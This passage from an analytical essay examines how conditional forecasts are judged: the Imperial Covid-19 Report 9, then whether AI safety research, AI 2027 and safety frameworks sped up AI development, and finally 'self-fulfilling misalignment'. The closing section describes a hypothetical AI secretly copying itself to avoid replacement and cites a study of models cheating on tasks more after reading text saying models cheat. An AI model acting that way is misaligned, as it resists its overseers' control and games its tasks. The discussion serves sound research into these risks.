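The fatality rate is the most important of these checks for the no-action forecast. Surveys of antibodies in people's blood, available from late April 2020, allowed researchers to estimate how many people had caught the virus, including those who never took a test. If 5 million people had been infected and 45,000 had died, for example, the rate would be 0.9 per cent. But Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models* explains that the rate depends on the population and its circumstances as well as on the virus. Ferguson says France's rate in the first wave was half of Britain's. A government can therefore change even the fatality rate, for instance by protecting care homes.

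The forecasts for suppression are a better test than the no-action figure of 510,000 deaths because they assumed policies closer to what the government did. With all four suppression measures in place, the highest forecast was 48,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. The Inquiry's figures imply that England alone had about that many by 1 July 2020. So the forecasts closest to the chosen policy were too low, whereas critics of the 510,000 figure would expect them to be too high.

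It isn't a clear failure, however, because Britain acted later than in any of the suppression scenarios. The latest starting point in the model was 400 new intensive care cases in a week, and the country had passed that by 22 March. Part of the problem was that the modellers didn't know how far the epidemic had spread. Ferguson estimates that it was about two weeks further along than it appeared from the data available on 11 March.

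Report 9 also forecast that infections would rise again if the government relaxed suppression before a vaccine was available. The government did relax its measures, and a second wave followed in the autumn. This conditional forecast succeeded, but it was not very surprising, since the same thing had happened in American cities during the 1918 influenza pandemic.

The model's largest omission was voluntary behaviour, although Ferguson and colleagues thought people would very probably become more cautious without government orders. In many places, people reduced their contacts before governments told them to. Sweden relied mainly on advice, although it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and closed secondary schools. Contacts there fell almost as much as in many other European countries, and the epidemic shrank, though more slowly than in Britain or Denmark.

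The forecast of 510,000 deaths therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the government had issued no orders. Some people would have stayed at home anyway, so the orders account only for the additional difference they made. But voluntary caution has limits. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020 and lost 0.25 per cent of its population in November and December. The same share of Great Britain's population would be about 160,000 people. Bulgaria's experience doesn't show what the British would have done, and Ferguson accepts that nobody will ever know.

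### Did the model change the pandemic?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jonathan Birch to show that the Imperial model influenced the government's scientific advisers. Birch traced how SAGE's advice changed during March 2020. SAGE first listed what various measures could achieve. By 9 March it was recommending mitigation but leaving the choice of measures open, and on 18 March it recommended a specific measure, closing schools. On 16 March it had discussed Report 9, which includes a graph of intensive care demand far above capacity. Birch suggests that some members may not have realised how large the gap was until then.

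The sequence fits the claim that the model changed SAGE's advice, but two other developments that week could have changed it without the graph. Health officials had already said that hospitals couldn't cope, and new data showed that the epidemic was more advanced than SAGE had thought. Ferguson also says that the government had already made the basic decision to suppress the epidemic when Report 9 came out.

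This last point counts against the published report more than against the modelling, since ministers had probably seen Ferguson's slides by then. A stronger objection is that the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine got very similar results from a different model. If the Imperial team had produced nothing, the government would probably have received much the same warning, perhaps a few days later. That delay could still have mattered, because the epidemic was doubling every four days.

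Any direct effect on the public is harder to establish. People who stayed at home may have seen the Imperial graph, but they may also have been reacting to news from Italian hospitals or to illness nearby. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often can't separate these influences. Separating them would require knowing what people had seen and when they changed their behaviour.

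### Methods for judging the advice

A conditional forecast is most useful if the adviser records it before the decision, with a date, a range and a precise description of each policy. The description matters because people can later disagree about which forecast applied. Critics say that Imperial predicted about 42,000 deaths in Sweden without a lockdown. Ferguson replies that the forecast was for mitigation, whereas Sweden achieved suppression without a lockdown. He has a point, but a minister can't guarantee that the measures they order will achieve suppression, so a forecast that depends on that result is of limited use to them.

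Even a precise record can't show what would have happened under the rejected policy. Advisers who make many forecasts can partly solve this problem, because decision-makers will ignore some of the forecasts, and the advisers can compare those with what happened. But if ministers act on the most alarming warnings and ignore the rest, the cases they ignore will turn out less badly for reasons unrelated to the advice.

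Comparing places that acted differently can supply some of the missing evidence. The places must have been similar beforehand and must have chosen their policies for reasons unrelated to how much danger they faced. They also need to measure the result in the same way. Countries tested for Covid at very different rates, so researchers often compare excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number normally expected.

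These conditions were hard to meet in March 2020, when nearly every European country introduced measures strong enough to suppress the epidemic, often several on the same day. In June 2020, Imperial researchers estimated that the measures in 11 countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths. But their method didn't estimate voluntary changes in behaviour, so the total could include deaths that people had prevented by their own caution. An article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent, and another study which found that countries that acted earlier had no fewer excess deaths.

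The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Comparing countries that all responded in some way mostly measures the added effect of stricter orders, whereas the 3.1 million estimate compares what happened with an epidemic that continued unchecked. Lockdown dates can also mislead, because a country that locks down on 16 March may still be late if its epidemic began early.

A third method is to run the model again with the policy the government actually adopted. Researchers need the original code and assumptions, and they should change one thing at a time. If the forecast becomes accurate when they enter only the real dates and measures, the model did well. If they also have to change how fast the virus spreads, the original assumption was wrong. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files that reproduce the report's main British results and have a certificate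 from CODECHECK. Reproducing a forecast shows only that the calculation is repeatable. A model with many adjustable numbers can often be made to match past deaths and still be wrong about a different policy.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's most widely reported statistic came from a later Imperial model. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (November 2025), the Inquiry stated that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. That is plausible for a fast-growing epidemic. If infections double every four days, they grow about 3.4-fold in a week (2^(7/4)), so taking every measure a week earlier could prevent up to 70 per cent of the deaths if nothing else changed.

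But the Inquiry had misdescribed the calculation. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, confirmed with Ferguson that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths don't measure the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. The regulator also objected to the Inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the figure. The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive, but the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

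Researchers can check the intermediate steps in a piece of advice without knowing what would have happened under another policy. Report 9's case for suppression depended on three claims: the measures would reduce contacts, fewer contacts would bring infections down, and hospitals would then cope. During the first lockdown, each infected person infected only about 0.6 to 0.7 others, so the second claim held. This method needs data on every step, which Britain mostly lacked before mid-March. Errors can also cancel out, so a model that overestimates how many patients need hospital care and underestimates how fast the virus spreads may still forecast the right number of beds.

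### The claim inside a recommendation

Pichler, König and colleagues (2026) argue that every recommendation contains a claim about which action will produce which effect, and under what conditions. Evaluators could test that claim, but they usually work separately from advisers and on a different timetable. In their editorial, *Science, Policy, and Advice*, published in the journal of the Austrian evaluation platform fteval, Pichler, König and colleagues call the link between a recommendation and evidence of its effect "the missing infrastructure" in most advisory systems.

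The editors offer little evidence for the word "most". They invited papers on evaluation for the same issue, received none that dealt with it directly, and treat that gap as a sign of the wider problem. British experience partly supports them. In December 2020, SAGE's modelling committee published an assessment of its short-term projections, so it did test some forecasts. But Ferguson says the committee had no clear way to follow up criticism of a model, and that nobody formally compared the harms of overreacting and underreacting in the early months.

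The government could have made Report 9's recommendation testable by writing down how far it expected contacts to fall, by what date, and what result would lead it to change course. It could then have asked people outside the Imperial team to check the results. No such test could show whether suppression was worth doing, since that also depends on how people value the lives saved and the freedom lost.

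Pichler and colleagues also recognise that their proposal is difficult to apply when advisers and officials develop a policy together, because it is hard to say what the officials would have done without the advice. A record of what officials planned before each meeting would help, though plans in a crisis may change several times a day.

### When an adviser claims that a warning was heeded

If a forecast disaster never happens, the adviser can always say, sometimes correctly, that people prevented it by following the advice. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare pandemic modellers to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If the patient changes his habits and survives, nobody concludes that the doctor was incompetent. But the doctor's warning rests on the records of many other patients, including some who didn't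 change. An adviser on a new pandemic has far fewer cases, so the adviser's claim needs more support.

An adviser who uses it should be able to produce four kinds of evidence:

- a dated record of the warning, including what the adviser expected if people acted
- proof that people changed what they did after the warning
- a reason to think the change was large and early enough to matter (new Covid measures took two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, so they couldn't explain a fall in admissions the next day)
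- independent evidence of the danger, such as worse results in similar places that didn't act.

This would support the claim that the danger was real. To claim credit for preventing it, the adviser must also show that the warning caused the change. For Report 9, the evidence that the danger was real is fairly good. The forecasts were public before the lockdown, contacts fell sharply, and the fatality rate and Bulgaria's experience suggest that an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed a very large number of people. The evidence doesn't confirm the forecast of 510,000 deaths, and it gives even less support to the claim that the report itself changed the government's decision.

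An analyst who had warned of the missile gap could have claimed that the American build-up deterred the Soviet Union. The warning had a date on it, and the United States acted on it. The claim would still fail this test, because the Soviet government had held back from building more missiles for its own reasons.

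## Have AI safety researchers changed the course of AI development?

Critics accused nuclear strategists of feeding the arms build-up they feared, and AI safety researchers now face a similar charge. By warning that AI could become dangerously powerful, they may have convinced others that it would become powerful, and led some of them to fund it, build it or try to develop it before a rival did. The charge doesn't require bad motives. Researchers could have had this effect through the people and money behind AI companies, through forecasts, or through the measures and rules they designed. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

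### How warnings helped to found AI companies

In 2010, few investors would back a company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute that studied the dangers of AGI, and its Singularity Summit was one place to meet investors who might back such a company. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit. Hassabis has said that he used a party at the home of Peter Thiel, an investor who supported the institute, to get Thiel's attention. Thiel's fund became an early investor in DeepMind, which Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded that year. Legg took the warnings about AGI seriously, and in 2011 called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

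OpenAI's founding is more directly linked to concerns about AI safety. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

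In 2023 Altman went further and wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knows why he started his own company, but by then he was arguing in public with Yudkowsky, who wanted such companies to stop. The 2015 email is better evidence because he wrote it privately, before he had a company to defend. It shows that fear of AI and fear of Google together motivated him, but not which mattered more.

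Safety-minded donors also funded some early AI development. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave OpenAI $30 million. It made the grant in 2017 and received a board seat, which it hoped to use to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, more than 400 times as much as the foundation gave. The grant could still have mattered more than its size suggests, since early money helps a young organisation survive, but OpenAI had other rich backers in 2017.

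Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left the company and started Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, led its first large investment round. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that a safety-focused company was good to have, but that starting another one was also proliferation. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and at first kept it for research. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become widely popular.

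There is good evidence that worries about safety helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, and some evidence that the community around those worries helped DeepMind find funding. This does not establish that AI arrived sooner as a result. Google had an AI laboratory from 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 without any safety motive. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely. That suggests OpenAI hastened the public release of chatbots, though nobody knows what its founders would have built if they had never worried about AI.

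The community's influence also spread through careers. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (First Monday, 2024), describes how several groups interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and in threats to human survival merged into one community around AI safety. It traces how the community's ideas spread through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Members then take jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the debate.

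Ahmed makes a stronger claim in the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. Its summary describes a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China. The ethnography supports the claim that the community reproduces its urgency better than it supports the claim about China. It shows how a belief in urgent danger can pass from a forum to a career adviser to a new employee at an AI company. But a belief can spread this way whether or not it is true, and a study of how ideas spread can't measure how much they sped up AI development.

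### Did learning from human feedback speed up AI?

The hardest case for safety researchers is a technique they invented for training AI systems on human judgements, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. A person compares pairs of a model's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict which attempts people prefer, and the first model practises until it gets high scores from the second. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They hoped the method would help future systems do what people want.

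Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made products better. In 2022, OpenAI used the technique on its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the technique a breakthrough that enabled systems like ChatGPT. If this is right, safety research helped create the product that drew in much of the later investment and competition.

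Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, replied to this criticism in 2023. He accepted that the work had some effect on commercial progress but thought it had little effect on when dangerous AI would arrive, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that holding such methods back would leave models with untapped abilities that somebody could later release all at once.

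Some evidence supports the first point. One of OpenAI's commercial models in 2022, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating good answers, without the practice stage. Companies therefore had a simpler substitute for at least part of the technique. But the good answers included ones that people had rated highly, so the substitute also depended on human feedback, and OpenAI chose the fuller method for ChatGPT. The safety researchers probably made useful chatbots arrive sooner, but someone else would probably have made one within a few years. Christiano's second point is harder to test because it compares actual progress with a sudden jump that didn't happen.

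### AI 2027

Forecasts could also speed up AI development by persuading investors that AI will be valuable or governments that a rival will get it first. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In its month-by-month story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and AI wipes out humanity, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

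The forecasters anticipated the charge that they were helping to bring about what they predicted. They wrote in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this", they added, and said they hoped the scenario would not come true. The footnote is good evidence of their intentions, but not of how readers would respond.

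Kokotajlo said in Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that he worried AI companies would put AI 2027 in their pitches to investors and cite the Chinese threat in it as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he argued that the companies already wanted to do these things and would have found something else to cite. He also thought the public needed to know where AI was heading, and compared keeping quiet to refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver accelerated.

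He also said that many people at AI companies already expected events roughly like those in AI 2027 but were too busy to write about them. If so, the companies learned little from the forecast, and it would have mainly affected outsiders.

One of those outsiders was the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. The columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, which could leave the United States at the mercy of Chinese AI.

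People who think AI 2027 backfired can cite Vance's answer, because a story meant to make a pause thinkable seems to have left him thinking about China. Its defenders can reply that he did not dismiss a pause, which is surprising because his administration had ordered officials to pursue American dominance in AI that January, before the forecast appeared. The interview shows that the forecast reached the White House, but not that it changed Vance's views, because nobody asked him the same question before he read it.

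Within days of AI 2027's release, two large Chinese news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried an article that gave a timeline of the forecast without any of the parts about China. Several other Chinese accounts also left out the race between China and the United States. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, and many commenters objected to the forecast's hostile picture of China or called it half science fiction. Most of the other posts from that week had small audiences. If AI 2027 has pushed China into a race, it probably didn't do so through the Chinese press, though Chinese officials can read the English original.

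The forecasters have since changed their dates more than once. Even in spring 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2028 more likely than 2027. By August 2026, he put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 per cent, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected such an AI in 2027.

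Their main reason was a report published five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In their own model, the probability of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

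A forecast can come true early without being self-fulfilling, and this evidence would look much the same if nobody at Anthropic had read AI 2027. To show that the forecast helped cause the acceleration, someone would have to find a decision at the company that depended on it, such as moving staff or computing power to automated research.

The new forecast also assumes that no one deliberately slows AI down, but the forecasters call for a slowdown. If the companies pause, the forecast will remain untested, as Imperial's no-action forecast for Covid-19 did.

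The update shows how quickly one estimate can change other researchers' views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had also used the METR report to argue that AI might be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers who see three alarming publications in a week may count them as three pieces of evidence, even though all three rest heavily on one assessment that outsiders can't fully check.

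### Moore's law as a precedent

RAND, which once employed many of the nuclear strategists, has examined how AI forecasts might influence AI development. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Forecasts can also alarm regulators. The researchers had AI models write most of the report's first draft, then revised and checked it themselves.

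Their precedent is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the expected pace to every two years. The American semiconductor industry later used the trend as a baseline for its shared plans. A shared baseline helped because many firms contribute to a chip. A company that makes circuit-printing machines needs to know years ahead how fine the circuits will be, and a chip designer needs to know that the machines will exist. Moore said in 1996 that his observation had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the trend.

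Moore's law was a forecast that became a target, but that doesn't prove it made chips improve faster. Firms would have competed to shrink their circuits anyway, and the law may mainly have helped them coordinate their timing. The target also didn't prevent progress from slowing when the engineering became harder. By 2015 Intel was taking about two and a half years per generation, although the target had not changed.

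AI has no shared industry plan of that kind, but AI companies watch one another closely, and forecasts of rapid progress could persuade each of them that the others will spend heavily. Sarma and colleagues give this as a reason to use forecasts cautiously, but they do not estimate how much any AI forecast has changed investment. They also note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

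### Who created the idea of a race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on AI risk, thinks the most harmful forecast has been the claim that China and the United States are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even if it is not racing now. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of the story, that a leading country might at some point be able to turn its advantage in AI into a lasting one.

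The Transformer article on the race, whose author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the underlying research, cites Chinese policy to support the claim about China. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The government also hadn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

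The same article gives good reasons to blame company lobbying more than safety researchers for the race story's success in Washington. Much of the lobbying came before AI 2027:

- In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that strict rules could leave the United States behind China.
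- In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, ran a website saying that it would let China take the lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site.
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the government's AI plan, including in its arguments for looser copyright rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that American politicians use the race in the same way, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz telling the country to "outrace" China in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. AI safety researchers mostly wanted more regulation, so they had little reason to promote the race as an argument against it.

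AI safety researchers helped to promote the argument that the United States has to stay ahead in AI so that it can make AI safe. The government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Transformer cites reporting by WIRED that traces the policy to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter controls. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. He then started an investment fund that held shares in energy and chip companies.

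The best-documented influence of safety-minded people on the AI race is a policy meant to slow China down. The policy may have made China race harder, but that is conjecture. Chinese companies already had reasons to want their own chips before 2022, and American officials had treated China as a technological rival for years.

A scenario written to prevent an AI race may still encourage one. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, later published AI 2040, in which the United States and China agree to slow down. A consultant whom the project paid to criticise the new scenario objected that it starts from distrust between the two countries, which makes racing look like the default and cooperation look naive.

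### An experiment on falling behind

People may take more risks if they believe they are losing a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

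The groups had very different incentives. In an average game, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only about 7 if it was 90 per cent.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. The clearest pattern they found afterwards was that people copied their rivals. Suppose a player had an even chance of choosing Unsafe when the two players were level and had both just chosen Safe. In the fitted model, that chance would be about 65 per cent if the rival had just chosen Unsafe instead.

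The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out what participants had done in the first round. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

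Because the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The participants also weren't running AI companies. Because they all knew they were in a race, the experiment can't show whether talk of a race creates one. It does suggest how a false belief might become true. If one company wrongly thinks its rival is cutting corners and does the same, the rival will see a real unsafe choice and may copy it.

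### How measures and rules reached companies and governments

Researchers have had a more visible effect on how companies and governments decide which AI systems need special care. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's working time, which may be only minutes.

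The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Progress is less impressive where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

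People now use METR's chart to make arguments about AI as well as to measure its progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Engineers and businesspeople often post it to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers. Safety researchers can use the chart to warn ministers, and companies can use it to raise money.

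Companies could also start tuning their models to improve their measured time horizons. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking where people vote for the better of two answers, but released a substantially different version to the public. This is an example of Goodhart's law with a different measure, and there is no comparable evidence that a company has tuned a model to improve its time horizon. METR's move to new tasks would make such tuning harder.

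Two older ideas went further and became part of company policy and law. One was to require extra safeguards for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The other was the safety framework, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Idea | Early source | Company use | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|
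| Compute threshold | *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by university, think-tank and company researchers | Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after each fourfold rise in effective training compute | US order of October 2023 (10^26 operations); EU AI Act (10^25); California's SB 53 (10^26) |
| Safety framework | ARC Evals, which became METR, in 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024 | EU code of practice and SB 53, both 2025 |
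| Time horizon | METR, March 2025 | OpenAI included METR's estimate in its safety report on GPT-5 in 2025 | Sarma and colleagues suggest it as a warning indicator |

Researchers' influence is most clearly documented for safety frameworks. When Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, it thanked ARC Evals for ideas and expertise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and California made them compulsory for the largest developers the following year. The evidence that researchers influenced the compute threshold is mostly timing. Several groups were discussing the idea in 2023, and officials could have reached it themselves, because computing power is one of the few things about a model that a developer can measure before training it.

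These rules have changed some decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 model would help people make dangerous weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards under its framework, though it still released the model. Companies may also loosen their rules in response to competition. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

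Laws can be even less durable. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after heavy lobbying. A compute threshold may also stop covering the models it was meant to cover. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below both the American and European limits.

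Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises this influence on different grounds, arguing that governments increasingly design their rules around hypothetical future systems while laws on workplace surveillance and labour rights fall behind. The 2023 order covered civil rights and employment, but its reporting duties for the most powerful models fit this criticism and were the part closest to what safety researchers had proposed. If this criticism is right, safety researchers have changed what governments worry about, even where they have not affected the pace of AI development.

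### Would AI have advanced anyway?

People who defend safety researchers usually argue that powerful AI was coming whatever the researchers said. Chips were getting cheaper, the internet had supplied huge amounts of text, and large companies had strong commercial reasons to build better models. These facts make it very likely that advanced AI would exist today even if Yudkowsky had never written about it.

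But even if AI was inevitable, safety researchers could have done harm by speeding it up. Suppose their warnings brought a dangerous system forward by two years, and it arrived one year before they could finish the work needed to make it safe. The warnings would then have done harm. If the same warnings had also brought the safety work forward by three years, they would have done good. People who argue over whether AI was inevitable often don't compare these two effects, and nobody has good figures for either.

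Altman's 2015 email shows another weakness in the defence. He used the claim that nobody could stop AI as a reason to start building it. If several groups reason this way, each can truthfully say the others would have gone ahead without it, but together they create the competition they describe.

Kokotajlo's argument about silence is stronger. Governments can't prepare for a danger they have never heard of, and without public forecasts they would depend on what the companies chose to tell them. Safety frameworks and outside testing would probably have come later, or not at all, if researchers had kept quiet. But this argument doesn't justify every way of writing a warning. Researchers could warn about losing control of AI without a plot in which China is the villain, or describe a dangerous ability without explaining how to build it.

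### Evidence that could settle the question

Some of these claims are testable. Researchers could test whether AI 2027 makes people want to race by randomly assigning readers to the original, a version without China, or an unrelated article, then asking whether they would support a pause. If support were lowest among readers of the original, that would be evidence for the claim. Congressional staff would be better participants than the general public, although few might agree to take part.

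Researchers could check, without an experiment, whether developers adjust their training to avoid rules that apply above a compute threshold. If they do, an unusual number of models should fall just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Tax economists use a similar method when they look for an unusual number of people whose declared income is just below the point where a higher rate begins. For AI models, the method would only work if companies disclosed their training compute accurately, which many no longer do.

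The effect of training with human feedback is harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without it. OpenAI's records could still show whether the company had a version of ChatGPT trained only by imitation, how much worse testers thought it was, and whether managers would have released it. If they would have, the safety researchers' contribution to the boom was probably small.

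The best evidence about founders and funders would be private documents written before each decision, like Altman's email, especially any that discuss what else they might have done with the money. Lawsuits have already made some of these documents public. Evidence about a race would also have to include Chinese documents that show whether officials increased spending on AGI in response to American statements or had already planned to.

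## Does writing about dangerous AI change how AI systems behave?

Warnings about AI reach investors and ministers through people who read them, but may also reach AI systems directly. Developers train language models on text that includes descriptions of AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown. In the first stage, pretraining, a model is trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape its conduct, for example by rewarding helpful answers. A researcher who publishes a study of a deceptive AI may therefore add to the text from which later models learn how an AI acts.

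Suppose a safety researcher writes a scenario in which an AI learns that engineers plan to replace it and secretly copies itself to another computer. Many stories and essays have similar plots. A later model, trained on such text and working as a company's email assistant, finds a message about its own replacement. In the plots it learned from, the AI most likely copies itself next, and the model may do the same unless post-training has taught it otherwise. The scenario would then be a self-fulfilling forecast, although, as with the option-pricing formula, it could come true without anyone believing it.

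### Where the idea came from

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what an AI system's developers intend. Turner proposed measuring the effect in existing models, then comparing remedies on small models, and then having a company try them on large ones. The idea goes back to at least 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus described language models as simulators of the characters in their training text, which implies that "an AI" is one of those characters. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, cite a study in which models cheated more on tasks after training on documents stating that language models cheat, and less after training on documents stating the opposite.

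Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since discussed the hypothesis. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical commentary, quotes him on the "many science-fiction stories involving AIs rebelling against humanity" in training data, and suggests that he may consider these stories the most important source of misalignment. The quoted passages support only the weaker claim that he takes the hypothesis seriously. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

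### A controlled test

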